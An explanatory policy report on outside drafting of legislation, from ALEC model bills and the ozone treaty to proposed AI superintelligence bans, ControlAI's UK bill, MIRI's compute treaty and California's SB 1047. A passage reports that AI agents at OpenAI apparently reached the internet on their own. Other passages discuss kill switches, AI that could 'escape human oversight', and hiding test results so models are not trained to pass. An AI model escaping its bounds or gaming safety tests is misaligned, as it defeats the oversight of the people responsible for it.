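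The best evidence on how common this is comes from *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (Gluck and Bressman, 2013). In 2011 and 2012, Gluck and Bressman interviewed 137 congressional staff from a pool of roughly 650 committee lawyers and professional drafters, and asked each person the same 171 questions. The sample covered 26 committees and was split almost evenly between the parties and the chambers. However, participation was voluntary, and those who took part seem to have been older than their colleagues and to have attended higher-ranked law schools.

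Staff in the survey attributed 34 per cent of first drafts to outside groups and policy experts, and 25 per cent to the White House and agencies. These figures are the staff's impressions, since nobody traced the drafts. In earlier interviews with staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Nourse and Schacter also found that aides, lobbyists and professional drafters write the laws.

In a second article from the same survey, Bressman and Gluck describe a gap between the aides who settle the policy and the drafters who often choose the words. Each committee also writes its part of a large bill in its own way, so a word can change meaning from one part to the next. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what each bill will cost, affects the wording too. One aide said of tax and spending bills that "you live and die by the score", meaning the office's estimate, and others described sending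 the office draft after draft until the estimate fell within the target. A campaign's clause can therefore change for reasons unrelated to its merits.

In the United Kingdom, the government writes most of the bills that become law. Civil servants work out the policy, and their department's lawyers send written instructions to the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, a team of government lawyers who draft the text. A committee of ministers must approve the bill before it goes to Parliament. MPs then examine it clause by clause, but the government usually has a majority and proposes most of the amendments that pass. A British campaign therefore has to persuade ministers, as Friends of the Earth did with its climate bill. An American campaign can approach any of the 535 members of Congress, but getting one to introduce a bill is only a small step toward a law.

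### Bills written to be copied

State legislators often have much less help than members of Congress, and many work part-time. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group founded in 1973, writes model bills for them on subjects from taxes to prisons. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights wrote its model ordinance for city councils in a similar position.

ALEC brings companies and legislators together in task forces that vote on draft bills, which then go to its board. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez 2014) reports that about 2,000 state lawmakers were members, roughly a third of the total. They paid $50 a year, while companies paid between $7,000 and $25,000. Minutes obtained by the New York Times showed that corporate members sometimes blocked drafts that most of the legislators present wanted. ALEC also offers research, talking points and expert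 witnesses, often within hours of a request.

Hertel-Fernandez argued that this help would matter most to legislators who lacked time and staff. He tested this with a leaked ALEC list of 231 model bills that states enacted in 1995, comparing 49 states using a survey of legislators from the same year. States passed more ALEC bills when their legislators spent less time on policy and more on campaigning and constituents' problems. His model predicts about 14 enactments where legislators spent the least time on policy and about two where they spent the most. Conservative legislatures also passed more. In ten states for which he had sponsorship records, junior members without leadership posts were more likely to sponsor the bills.

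The comparison covers a single year and relies on ALEC's own list, and a group that sells memberships has an incentive to overcount. Hertel-Fernandez also suggests that weak capacity and conservatism reinforce each other, but the estimate of that effect was close to zero. The evidence for the separate effects of capacity and ideology looks stronger.

Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, used software to compare nearly 1,000 leaked model bills with all state legislation from 1995 to 2013. They estimated that legislators based 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted ones on these models.

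In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a similar search of nearly a million bills. It found that over eight years legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model bills, and that more than 2,100 of them had become law. One of the reporters said nobody had measured this before, but Farrell (2019) disputed that claim with good reason in *The Lavatories of Democracy*. The search looked for identical wording, so it missed bills that borrowed an idea and rephrased it. Matching text also can't prove that a model bill changed anybody's mind, since a legislator may have already wanted the law and used the model to save time.

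Later work has mostly tested the method. In 2020 Fridolin Linder, Bruce Desmarais and colleagues compared some 500,000 state bills with one another. Bills on the same policy shared more text, as they should if the method works. Republican legislators' bills also resembled one another more than Democrats' bills did.

Industry and conservative groups wrote most of the copied bills the newspapers found, but liberal groups write model bills too. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania Republican, had signed 72 copied bills, more than any other state legislator. He was the main sponsor of only one, a workplace smoking ban written by a liberal group. He had not known where the others came from, because Pennsylvania legislators invite colleagues to co-sponsor a bill by sending a short memo without the bill's text.

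A model state bill can also lead to a federal law. The Goldwater Institute, a conservative group in Arizona, promoted a "Right to Try" bill giving dying patients access to unapproved drugs, and 41 states passed a version. Its chief executive said the aim was to get the federal government's attention, and Congress passed a federal version in 2018. But about 1,000 patients a year were already getting such drugs through the Food and Drug Administration, which approved more than 90 per cent of requests.

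### The ozone experts

ALEC's members already know what they want, but governments facing a new technical problem may first need someone to explain what is going wrong. In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas proposed that "epistemic communities" often do this. These are networks of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. They differ from scientific disciplines, which may have no common policy aim, and from trade associations, whose members may share an interest without agreeing on causes. Haas expected these experts to have the most influence when officials were uncertain and when some of the experts held government posts.

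One of his main examples was the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In March 1985 governments signed a framework convention that promised research and cooperation but no cuts in CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that a large hole was opening in the ozone over Antarctica each spring.

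The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, froze consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then required cuts of 20 per cent and, by the end of the century, 50 per cent. Each gas is weighted by how much damage it does. CFC-12 counts as 1 and CFC-115 as 0.6, so a country that uses 100 tonnes of each has used 160 weighted tonnes. The limit applies to the weighted total, so a country can choose which gases to cut first.

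The members can tighten the cuts for listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote. Under the 1987 text, that majority also had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption. Under an amendment agreed in 1990, it must instead include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The new limits bind every member without further ratification. Expert panels must report on the science and the available substitutes at least every four years, in time for these decisions. In 1990 the members changed the 50 per cent cut into a complete phase-out by 2000. Members of the tobacco treaty can also update its guidelines to follow the science without ratification, but the guidelines are not binding.

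Haas's account fits much of this. Atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the State Department and the UN Environment Programme agreed on the cause and the remedy, and prepared the evidence that negotiators used. They also had a treaty that would repeatedly put expert reports on the agenda.

But shared knowledge does not explain the first number, a 50 per cent cut. It was a compromise between American negotiators, who wanted cuts of up to 95 per cent, and the European Community, which wanted little more than a cap on production. Britain fits Haas's account poorly. British scientists had found the Antarctic ozone hole, yet their government, with a large CFC maker to protect, resisted deep cuts during the talks. The American position had commercial support because Du Pont, the world's largest producer, backed international limits from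 1986 and expected to sell substitutes. An environmental group's lawsuit had also put the EPA under a deadline to decide whether to regulate CFCs at home.

The political scientist Karen Litfin further objected in 1994 that officials who selected and presented the evidence had more influence than any consensus among scientists. The science was still unsettled in 1987, and negotiators agreed not to discuss the Antarctic ozone hole because nobody had proved its cause. Haas's community included some of these officials, so the two accounts partly overlap. The experts seem to have mattered most in getting governments to negotiate and in tightening the limits later, while commercial interests did more to set the initial figure.

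### What Congress gave up in 1995

Congress once had its own technical experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 to study new technologies and set out options for lawmakers. The board had six Democrats and six Republicans, drawn equally from the House and Senate, and the office avoided recommending a particular policy. A 1988 report by the office examined how small a nuclear explosion seismic stations could detect, the question that had divided test ban negotiators since the 1950s.

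Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and promised to cut Congress's spending. They reduced House committee staff by about a third and stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost around $20 million a year. Critics complained that the office's reports often took more than a year and arrived too late for the vote, and some conservatives resented its doubts about President Reagan's missile defence programme. The law that created the office is still in force, but Congress has not funded it since 1995.

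Congress lost the technical staff who could check a lobbyist's figures and give both parties a common set of facts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that does some of the same work. Federal agencies provide much of the other technical help. In a survey cited by Sitaraman, 78 per cent of officials who write federal rules said their agency always or often gives technical help with bills. Shobe interviewed 54 agency staff and found them deeply involved in drafting and reviewing laws before Congress passed them. Their involvement brings expertise to the text, but it also lets an agency help write the law that will control it. Lobbyists and policy groups also help with bills, as ALEC does in the states.

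Scholars disagree about how much Congress's capacity to write laws has declined. Shobe (2014) argues that modern statutes are far better researched and drafted than those of forty years earlier, thanks to professional researchers, drafters and specialist committee staff. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes a long loss of the expertise that used to refine tax policy before it was drafted. Both may be right, since a well-drafted bill can still rest on a poor understanding of its subject.

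The drafters are now under strain as well. In August 2026, eight current and former officials told Politico that congressional offices and outside groups were sending the House office large numbers of AI-written proposals, many full of errors (*AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws*, 2026). According to The Next Web, one person said the office spent longer repairing these drafts than writing them from scratch would have taken. Burke (2025) told a House committee that the office had already begun to offer a faster service, which formats a client's text without any legal review. An outside group's wording can therefore enter Congress looking like a professional bill even though no government lawyer has examined it.

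### Who did the six jobs

The campaigns in the earlier sections got their text from many kinds of author, and some never found anyone to do other jobs.

| Campaign | Measuring the harm | Setting the number | Drafting the text | Sponsors and votes | Checking compliance | Enforcing and defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Townsend pensions | Weak: few could defend the figures | Townsend | The movement's committee | Clubs and McGroarty; lost in the House | Never reached | Never reached |
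| Clean Air Act, 1970 | Federal health scientists | The same scientists, rounded by senators | Billings and Jorling | Muskie, Baker and Eagleton | EPA and the states | EPA and citizen suits |
| 0.08 alcohol limit | Grand Rapids researchers | Castle; NHTSA | Two federal agencies | Lowey, Lautenberg and MADD | Police; NHTSA's lawyers | Prosecutors; withheld road money |
| Smoke-free ordinances | Surgeon General; EPA | Not needed: a full indoor ban | Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights | Local groups and councils | Inspectors and complaints | Fines; campaigners fighting preemption |
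| UK Climate Change Act | Climate scientists; Stern | Climate Change Committee | Friends of the Earth, then government | Friends of the Earth and party leaders | Climate Change Committee | Campaigners' lawsuits; no fixed penalty |
| Nuclear freeze | Forsberg and other researchers | Undone: no agreed baseline | Kennedy, Hatfield and others; not binding | Passed the House, failed in the Senate | Undone for warheads | Undone |
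| Nuclear test ban | Scientists | Zero | Geneva negotiators | Undone: Senate refused | Monitoring stations | Undone: not in force |
| Landmine ban | Red Cross surgeons | Zero | Austrian diplomats | Canada and the campaign | Campaign's Landmine Monitor | Public pressure; no fines |
| Autonomous weapons ban | Barely begun | Undone | Chair of the expert group | Undone: consensus rule | Undone | Undone |

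Campaigners wrote the first text in three of the nine cases. One of those, the Townsend Plan, failed badly, so having a bill does not guarantee success. Friends of the Earth, however, gained a great deal from having one early. Movements measured the harm even less often than they drafted the text, and relied on researchers whom governments or professional bodies already trusted to do it.

The freeze and the autonomous weapons campaign have the most gaps, but both faced opposition from the governments whose weapons they wanted to limit. That opposition may have kept the jobs from being finished, so the gaps may be partly a result of the campaigns' failure as well as a cause of it.

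### The case against outside drafting

Voters cannot remove the lawyer at a company or campaign group who wrote a bill, as they can a legislator. The newspapers' investigation gave opponents of outside drafting plenty of evidence. ALEC's Asbestos Transparency Act, introduced in at least 32 states and enacted in 12, made sick people apply to a compensation trust before they could sue a company. Its Colorado sponsor relied on an expert witness without knowing that the witness also worked for the US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby. The reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills, and 20 of them did not know the source or said they had written part of the bill themselves.

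Scientific experts raise a similar problem even when nobody pays them to favour one side. A researcher may know how CFCs destroy ozone and still have no better claim than anyone else to decide how much a refrigerator should cost.

Defenders reply that legislators have always depended on other people's drafts. Allison Anderman of the Giffords Law Center, a gun control group, told the reporters, "This is how all laws are written." Elected members still vote on the result, and without outside help a part-time legislature might pass nothing on a difficult subject, or pass something unworkable. Hundreds of towns adopted smoke-free ordinances because a campaign group gave councils a text they could use, which anyone could read and debate in public.

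That reply works for an open draft from a known author, but not when the sponsor has no idea who wrote the bill. The supply of drafts is also uneven. Hertel-Fernandez told the reporters that progressive groups had not matched ALEC because they had invested less in lasting relationships with legislators. Groups with no money for lawyers and annual meetings are even further behind.

His study of the states suggests giving legislators more staff and time, since those who had them used fewer ready-made bills. Publishing a draft for comment before anyone introduces it, as the Senate health committee did in 2013, would also let the people a bill affects see it while its wording can still change. Sitaraman thinks this works mainly when both parties have already agreed on the draft, because a party that publishes alone gives its opponents a text to attack, and any later change looks like a retreat.

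## What have AI safety campaigners asked for, and have they written it as law?

AI safety campaigners started with public letters that no official could have enforced. Some have since begun drafting legal texts, as Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights did for town councils. One group has put a full bill before the British Parliament, and another has published a draft treaty that includes numerical limits and inspectors.

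### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Training builds a model's abilities by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips. More than 1,000 people signed the request, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They wanted the pause to start immediately and last "at least 6 months", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. They did not explain how anyone would tell that a half-trained model was more powerful than GPT-4, or who would check. Silicon Valley did not comply, according to Semafor's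 *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, which was easy because it required nothing of them.

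The demands grew more specific in 2025. That September, more than 200 researchers and officials, ten of them Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI, according to The AI Track's *Leading AI, Business, and Media Figures Call for Superintelligence Ban*. They wanted an agreement by the end of 2026 but left governments to choose the lines.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. According to its newsletter, the ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that companies could build superintelligence safely and "strong public buy-in". AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 initial signatories, including Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Donald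 Trump's former aide Steve Bannon. The total later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The statement did not specify who would judge when scientists had reached a consensus, or whether buy-in meant a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026, proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Sanders pointed to AI agents at OpenAI that had gotten onto the internet on their own in July, according to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

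### What a ban has to specify

Three texts are meant to supply the parts of an enforceable rule that the October 2025 statement lacks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, summarizes the Sanders and Casar bill. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risk, wrote the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* for the United Kingdom. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley.

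| Part of the rule | Sanders and Casar | ControlAI | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Any person or entity | Anyone doing the work in the UK | Member states and everyone in their territory |
| Trigger | AI that matches people at a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | AI that could defeat the army, government, intelligence services or police | AI that could destroy humanity; in practice, any training above a set amount of computing |
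| Duty | Do not develop or deploy it; pause advanced AI | Do not develop or deploy it, or work on listed dangerous skills | Do not train above the limit; get approval for smaller runs |
| When | Pause lasts until the new agency has rules | Three months after the bill becomes law | Declare large groups of chips within 120 days |
| Who checks | A new cabinet-level agency | Inspectors sent by the Home Secretary | American and Chinese inspectors |
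| Breach | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Up to life in prison; fines of £18 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is greater | Halt the run; then diplomacy, sanctions or stronger action |

The hardest part of a ban to write is the definition of which systems trigger it. Sanders and Casar would ban any system that shows human-level performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would outlaw. This objection is strong against the half of the definition about human-level performance, but weaker against the other half, which covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

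A narrower definition creates a different problem, because somebody has to build and test a system to find out whether it could overthrow a government, and by then the ban has failed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. So a workable ban needs something that officials can measure earlier, as police use breath tests to stop drunk drivers before they crash.

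ControlAI and MIRI chose different measurements and gave them different legal force. Under MIRI's text, unauthorised training above the limit automatically counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. This resembles a per se drink-driving law, which makes driving over the limit an offence in itself. ControlAI's bill is closer to the older, presumptive drink-driving laws. If a developer's work has greatly improved a listed skill, the court presumes a substantial risk of superintelligence, but prosecutors must still show that the developer was reckless.

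### ControlAI's bill

ControlAI wrote its bill with the help of Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026.

The bill lists four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology. A skill counts only if the AI can use it without meaningful human direction. Deliberately improving one of these skills carries the same penalty as building superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. A company might therefore commit the offence by training a model to break into its customers' systems to help them fix security flaws.

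The bill also bans automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of building better AI without a person approving each main stage. AI already writes much of the code at the leading companies, so the meaning of "substantial" would matter as soon as the bill took effect.

ControlAI's text would require ministers to regulate computing power but leaves the amounts to them. Suppliers of chips and cloud computing that the Home Secretary had designated would keep a register of their customers, how much computing each one got and, where known, what for. Any supplier would have to report a suspicion that a customer was breaking the law. Ministers would also write the precautions that developers must take, explain to Parliament why those precautions should work, and review that explanation at least every six months.

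The inspection powers are more detailed. An inspector could enter business premises, copy records and make a company hand over an AI system for testing. The inspector could also forbid the company from watching the test or keeping the results, which would make it harder to train the next model to pass. If a system's skills came close to a dangerous level, ministers could order the company to stop for up to six months, even if it had not broken any rules.

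The published draft still needs work. The clause that punishes companies for ignoring the precautions refers to section 13(7), which covers ministers' reviews, instead of 13(9), which contains the offence. Government drafters would catch this quickly, but they work for ministers, who do not want the bill. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government does not consider a ban the "right approach" but is exploring narrower measures on national security.

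Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Like Friends of the Earth's draft climate bill, it can still be used to recruit MPs. Sobel says more than 125 members of both Houses support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

ControlAI is also seeking a smaller step, an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. The *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This differs from the definition in the group's bill, so if Parliament passed both, the law would contain two definitions.

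Supporters of early limits also have an older British example. In a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a member of the House of Lords recalled the Warnock committee, which in the 1980s proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory, before anyone could grow one for that long. Days are easy to count, but ControlAI's four skills have no such obvious unit.

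### MIRI's limit on computing power

MIRI's draft treaty would limit AI training by the number of small calculations, called floating-point operations, that a developer uses. Engineers can count these operations, and models trained with more of them tend to be more capable. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros) and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Runs above 10²² would need permission, and smaller ones would not.

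The proposed limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best available at the time, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Under the proposal, people could keep using those models but could not improve them much.

The draft would also require any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, to be kept in a declared facility, because inspectors cannot count calculations in a building they don't know about. The limit is based on how much computing 16 H100s can do. Running at a realistic half speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they reach 10²² in a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone breaking the rules with undeclared chips could therefore carry out a small forbidden run, but a large one would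 take too long to be much use.

Governments would register these chips within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. The register would give the treaty an agreed starting count, which the nuclear freeze never had. A developer planning a run above 10²² operations would hand over its code and an estimate of the run's size, and give inspectors supervised access to the data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be in the building and approve the run in writing. They could refuse it but could not take data away.

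Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can already find the largest data centres and could probably find those with around 10,000 H100s. Governments would have to find the rest through police and sales records. Scher and colleagues concede that it would be hard to prove that a government was not hiding chips from its own search.

The limit would also go out of date. Better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After two years, a run just under the limit could match a model that had once needed 9 × 10²⁴ operations, three times what DeepSeek-V3 used. For this reason, the draft bans some research into better training methods and allows only approved techniques in larger runs. The treaty's technical director could change the limit at once in an emergency, but only for thirty days. A lasting change would need both the United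 States and China to agree, whereas no single member of the ozone treaty can block one.

Several clauses of the draft are unfinished. The exact definition of an AI chip is left to a later annex, and Scher and colleagues admit in the commentary that the definition of AI may be broad enough to cover spellcheckers. They also accept that governments did not yet want such a treaty, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as sharing information.

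### The case against a pause or a ban

The most common objection is that China would carry on while the United States stopped. Scher and colleagues agree that an American pause alone might gain only about six months, which is why their treaty starts with both countries. In 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other countries and companies joined, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. President Trump has resisted new restrictions. He told the United Nations in September that AI would be renamed "super intelligence", which would complicate any attempt to ban superintelligence alone.

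Critics also fear how MIRI's plan would be enforced. Governments would gather chips into monitored buildings, inspect AI training and track researchers, and an authoritarian ruler could misuse all of these powers. Scher and colleagues admit this, and also that the United States would give up its lead in AI and people would lose useful new systems. They reply that if a company managed to control a superintelligence, between one and ten people could end up with unmatched power.

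Other opponents want to keep building AI and use it to solve the safety problem. This was the aim of a team at OpenAI that has since disbanded, and it is a focus of a team at Anthropic. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and that stronger ones may be too dangerous to use.

Their case depends heavily on how likely disaster is. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, and cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. Of those surveyed, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. Most respondents put the chance lower, but 38 per cent is a large minority for a risk that serious.

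### Small protests and worried voters

The street movement behind these demands is tiny. In March 2026, a protest called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's San Francisco office, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from the AI newsletter Transformer. The protesters asked company heads to promise to pause if everyone else did, which is close to what Hassabis and Amodei had said. The 1982 nuclear freeze rally was more than a thousand times larger, even by the lowest estimate of its size.

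PauseAI, the best-known protest group, has branches in the United States and Britain. It organises small demonstrations and forbids its members to break the law. Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch, has said that people who understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". In 2025 activists in the Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London office. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that the strikers targeted the companies and did not call on governments to act, so they had no bill to promote.

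Opinion polls show much wider unease, though often about other things:

- In a 2026 poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago, 53 per cent of Americans were "extremely" or "very" concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41 per cent a year earlier.
- An NBC News poll from the same year found that voters' views of AI were, on balance, more negative than their views of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.
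- In Britain in 2025, 72 per cent told the Ada Lovelace Institute that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in 2023.
- A 2025 poll by Seismic asked people about a list of worries, and extinction came last in every demographic group.

None of these questions was about a pause or a ban. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute published a poll with its October 2025 statement and announced that Americans "don't want" superintelligence. But the institute was itself campaigning for a prohibition. The independent polls suggest that a politician could safely vote for some regulation of AI, but they give much less reason to think that voters would reward a vote for MIRI's treaty.

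### Should AI safety become a mass movement?

Anton Leicht, a researcher and commentator on AI policy, argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that campaigners should not try to turn this unease into a movement, because useful AI policies keep changing with the technology. A movement formed around a pause at GPT-4's level, or a fixed computing limit of 10²⁵ operations, would have been demanding something unworkable by 2025. Experts can drop an outdated proposal quickly, but supporters who joined because of it may see the change as betrayal. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits and still judge themselves by the number of deaths, but AI safety campaigners cannot see whether the risk of extinction is falling.

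The Townsend movement had this trouble with its $200 pension. But the problem is smaller for a demand that names an outcome. "Ban superintelligence" has not gone out of date since 2025, and both ControlAI and MIRI let officials revise the technical rules for carrying it out. Such demands are vaguer, however, and Leicht also argues that if people simply want AI regulated, politicians can satisfy them with a law that does little for safety.

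Leicht also worries that public anger will look less genuine if safety donors organise it. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a bill, and he believes they did so because the anger looked genuine. If safety donors had organised the people who called to object, supporters of the ban could have dismissed them. He also expects extremists to damage the reputations of respectable experts, since the same donors often pay for both.

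Later events have given that warning some weight. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. Earlier, the Center for AI Safety had parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the words.

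Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, is more hopeful about radicals. Insulate Britain's road blockades were unpopular, but her group found that they drew much more attention to home insulation, and moderate groups then won policy changes. Leicht accepts that this can happen when the public can tell moderates and radicals apart, but doubts that it could in AI safety. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, prefers the example of the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined lobbying in Parliament with mass support. That campaign took twenty years to win its first ban, longer than many AI safety campaigners think they have.

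Others want AI safety campaigners to ally with people angry about AI's effects on jobs and children, or about data centres. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the result. Sherman says campaigners "need to run full speed ahead" towards worried parents and the neighbours of data centres. The early campaign against smoking offers some support for this strategy, since it grew by talking about secondhand smoke.

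Sanders has already tried to combine the causes. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop the building of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. The Senate's drafters prepared the text, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would slow the growth of computing power, a goal MIRI shares, and appeal to people who care mainly about their electricity bills. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Bannon both oppose data centres.

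Leicht fears that the popular causes in such an alliance would crowd out extinction risk. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI safety, has a similar fear and cites the dispute over data centres' water use, in which the two sides cannot agree on the facts. Transformer replies that extinction already comes last among the public's worries, and that campaigners may need allies to get it onto the agenda at all.

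Leicht would rather have many small groups, each speaking for people with a particular grievance, such as artists worried about copyright. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that gained influence by campaigning for laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

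## How did AI safety demands become state laws in California, New York and Illinois?

Encode, the youth organisation Leicht admires, has also worked on laws about catastrophic risk. In California an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which means it proposes the idea and lobbies for it while a legislator introduces the bill and carries it through both chambers. In 2024 Encode sponsored Senate Bill 1047 with two other groups. One was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction a year earlier. The other was Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that campaigns on economic policy. The bill's author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco.

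California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed a successor, SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish what they do about safety. New York and Illinois have since passed laws based on SB 53's text.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety plan, and build a way to shut down the model and every copy the developer controlled. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from a weapon such as an engineered virus, and a cyberattack or AI-committed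 crime that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

The strongest clause would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling such a harm. Developers would have judged the risk first, but the attorney general could have challenged their judgement in court, using the safety plan, test records and a yearly independent audit as evidence. Companies that rent out large amounts of computing power would have had to identify any customer who bought enough to train a covered model.

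Earlier drafts were stricter. As introduced, the bill called for a "positive safety determination", meaning a reasonable belief that a model did not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, according to Foley's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists at least six amended versions between May and August.

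The last large round of changes followed a letter from Anthropic in July, and Wiener accepted several of its requests:

- Developers no longer had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.
- A duty to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm became a duty to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases.
- A planned new state regulator became a nine-member board inside an existing agency, a change that Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* also describes.
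- The attorney general could seek fines only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Otherwise he could ask a court to order the company to comply.

Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed it, as did much of Silicon Valley, according to Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024). ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports that Wiener had presented the bill as a way to write into law the commitments that large AI companies had already made.

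### Why Newsom vetoed it

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom accepted that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but his main objection was to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model, so it would impose strict rules on a large system that did something trivial and none on a small one that handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. Any state law, he added, should be based on evidence about where the technology was heading.

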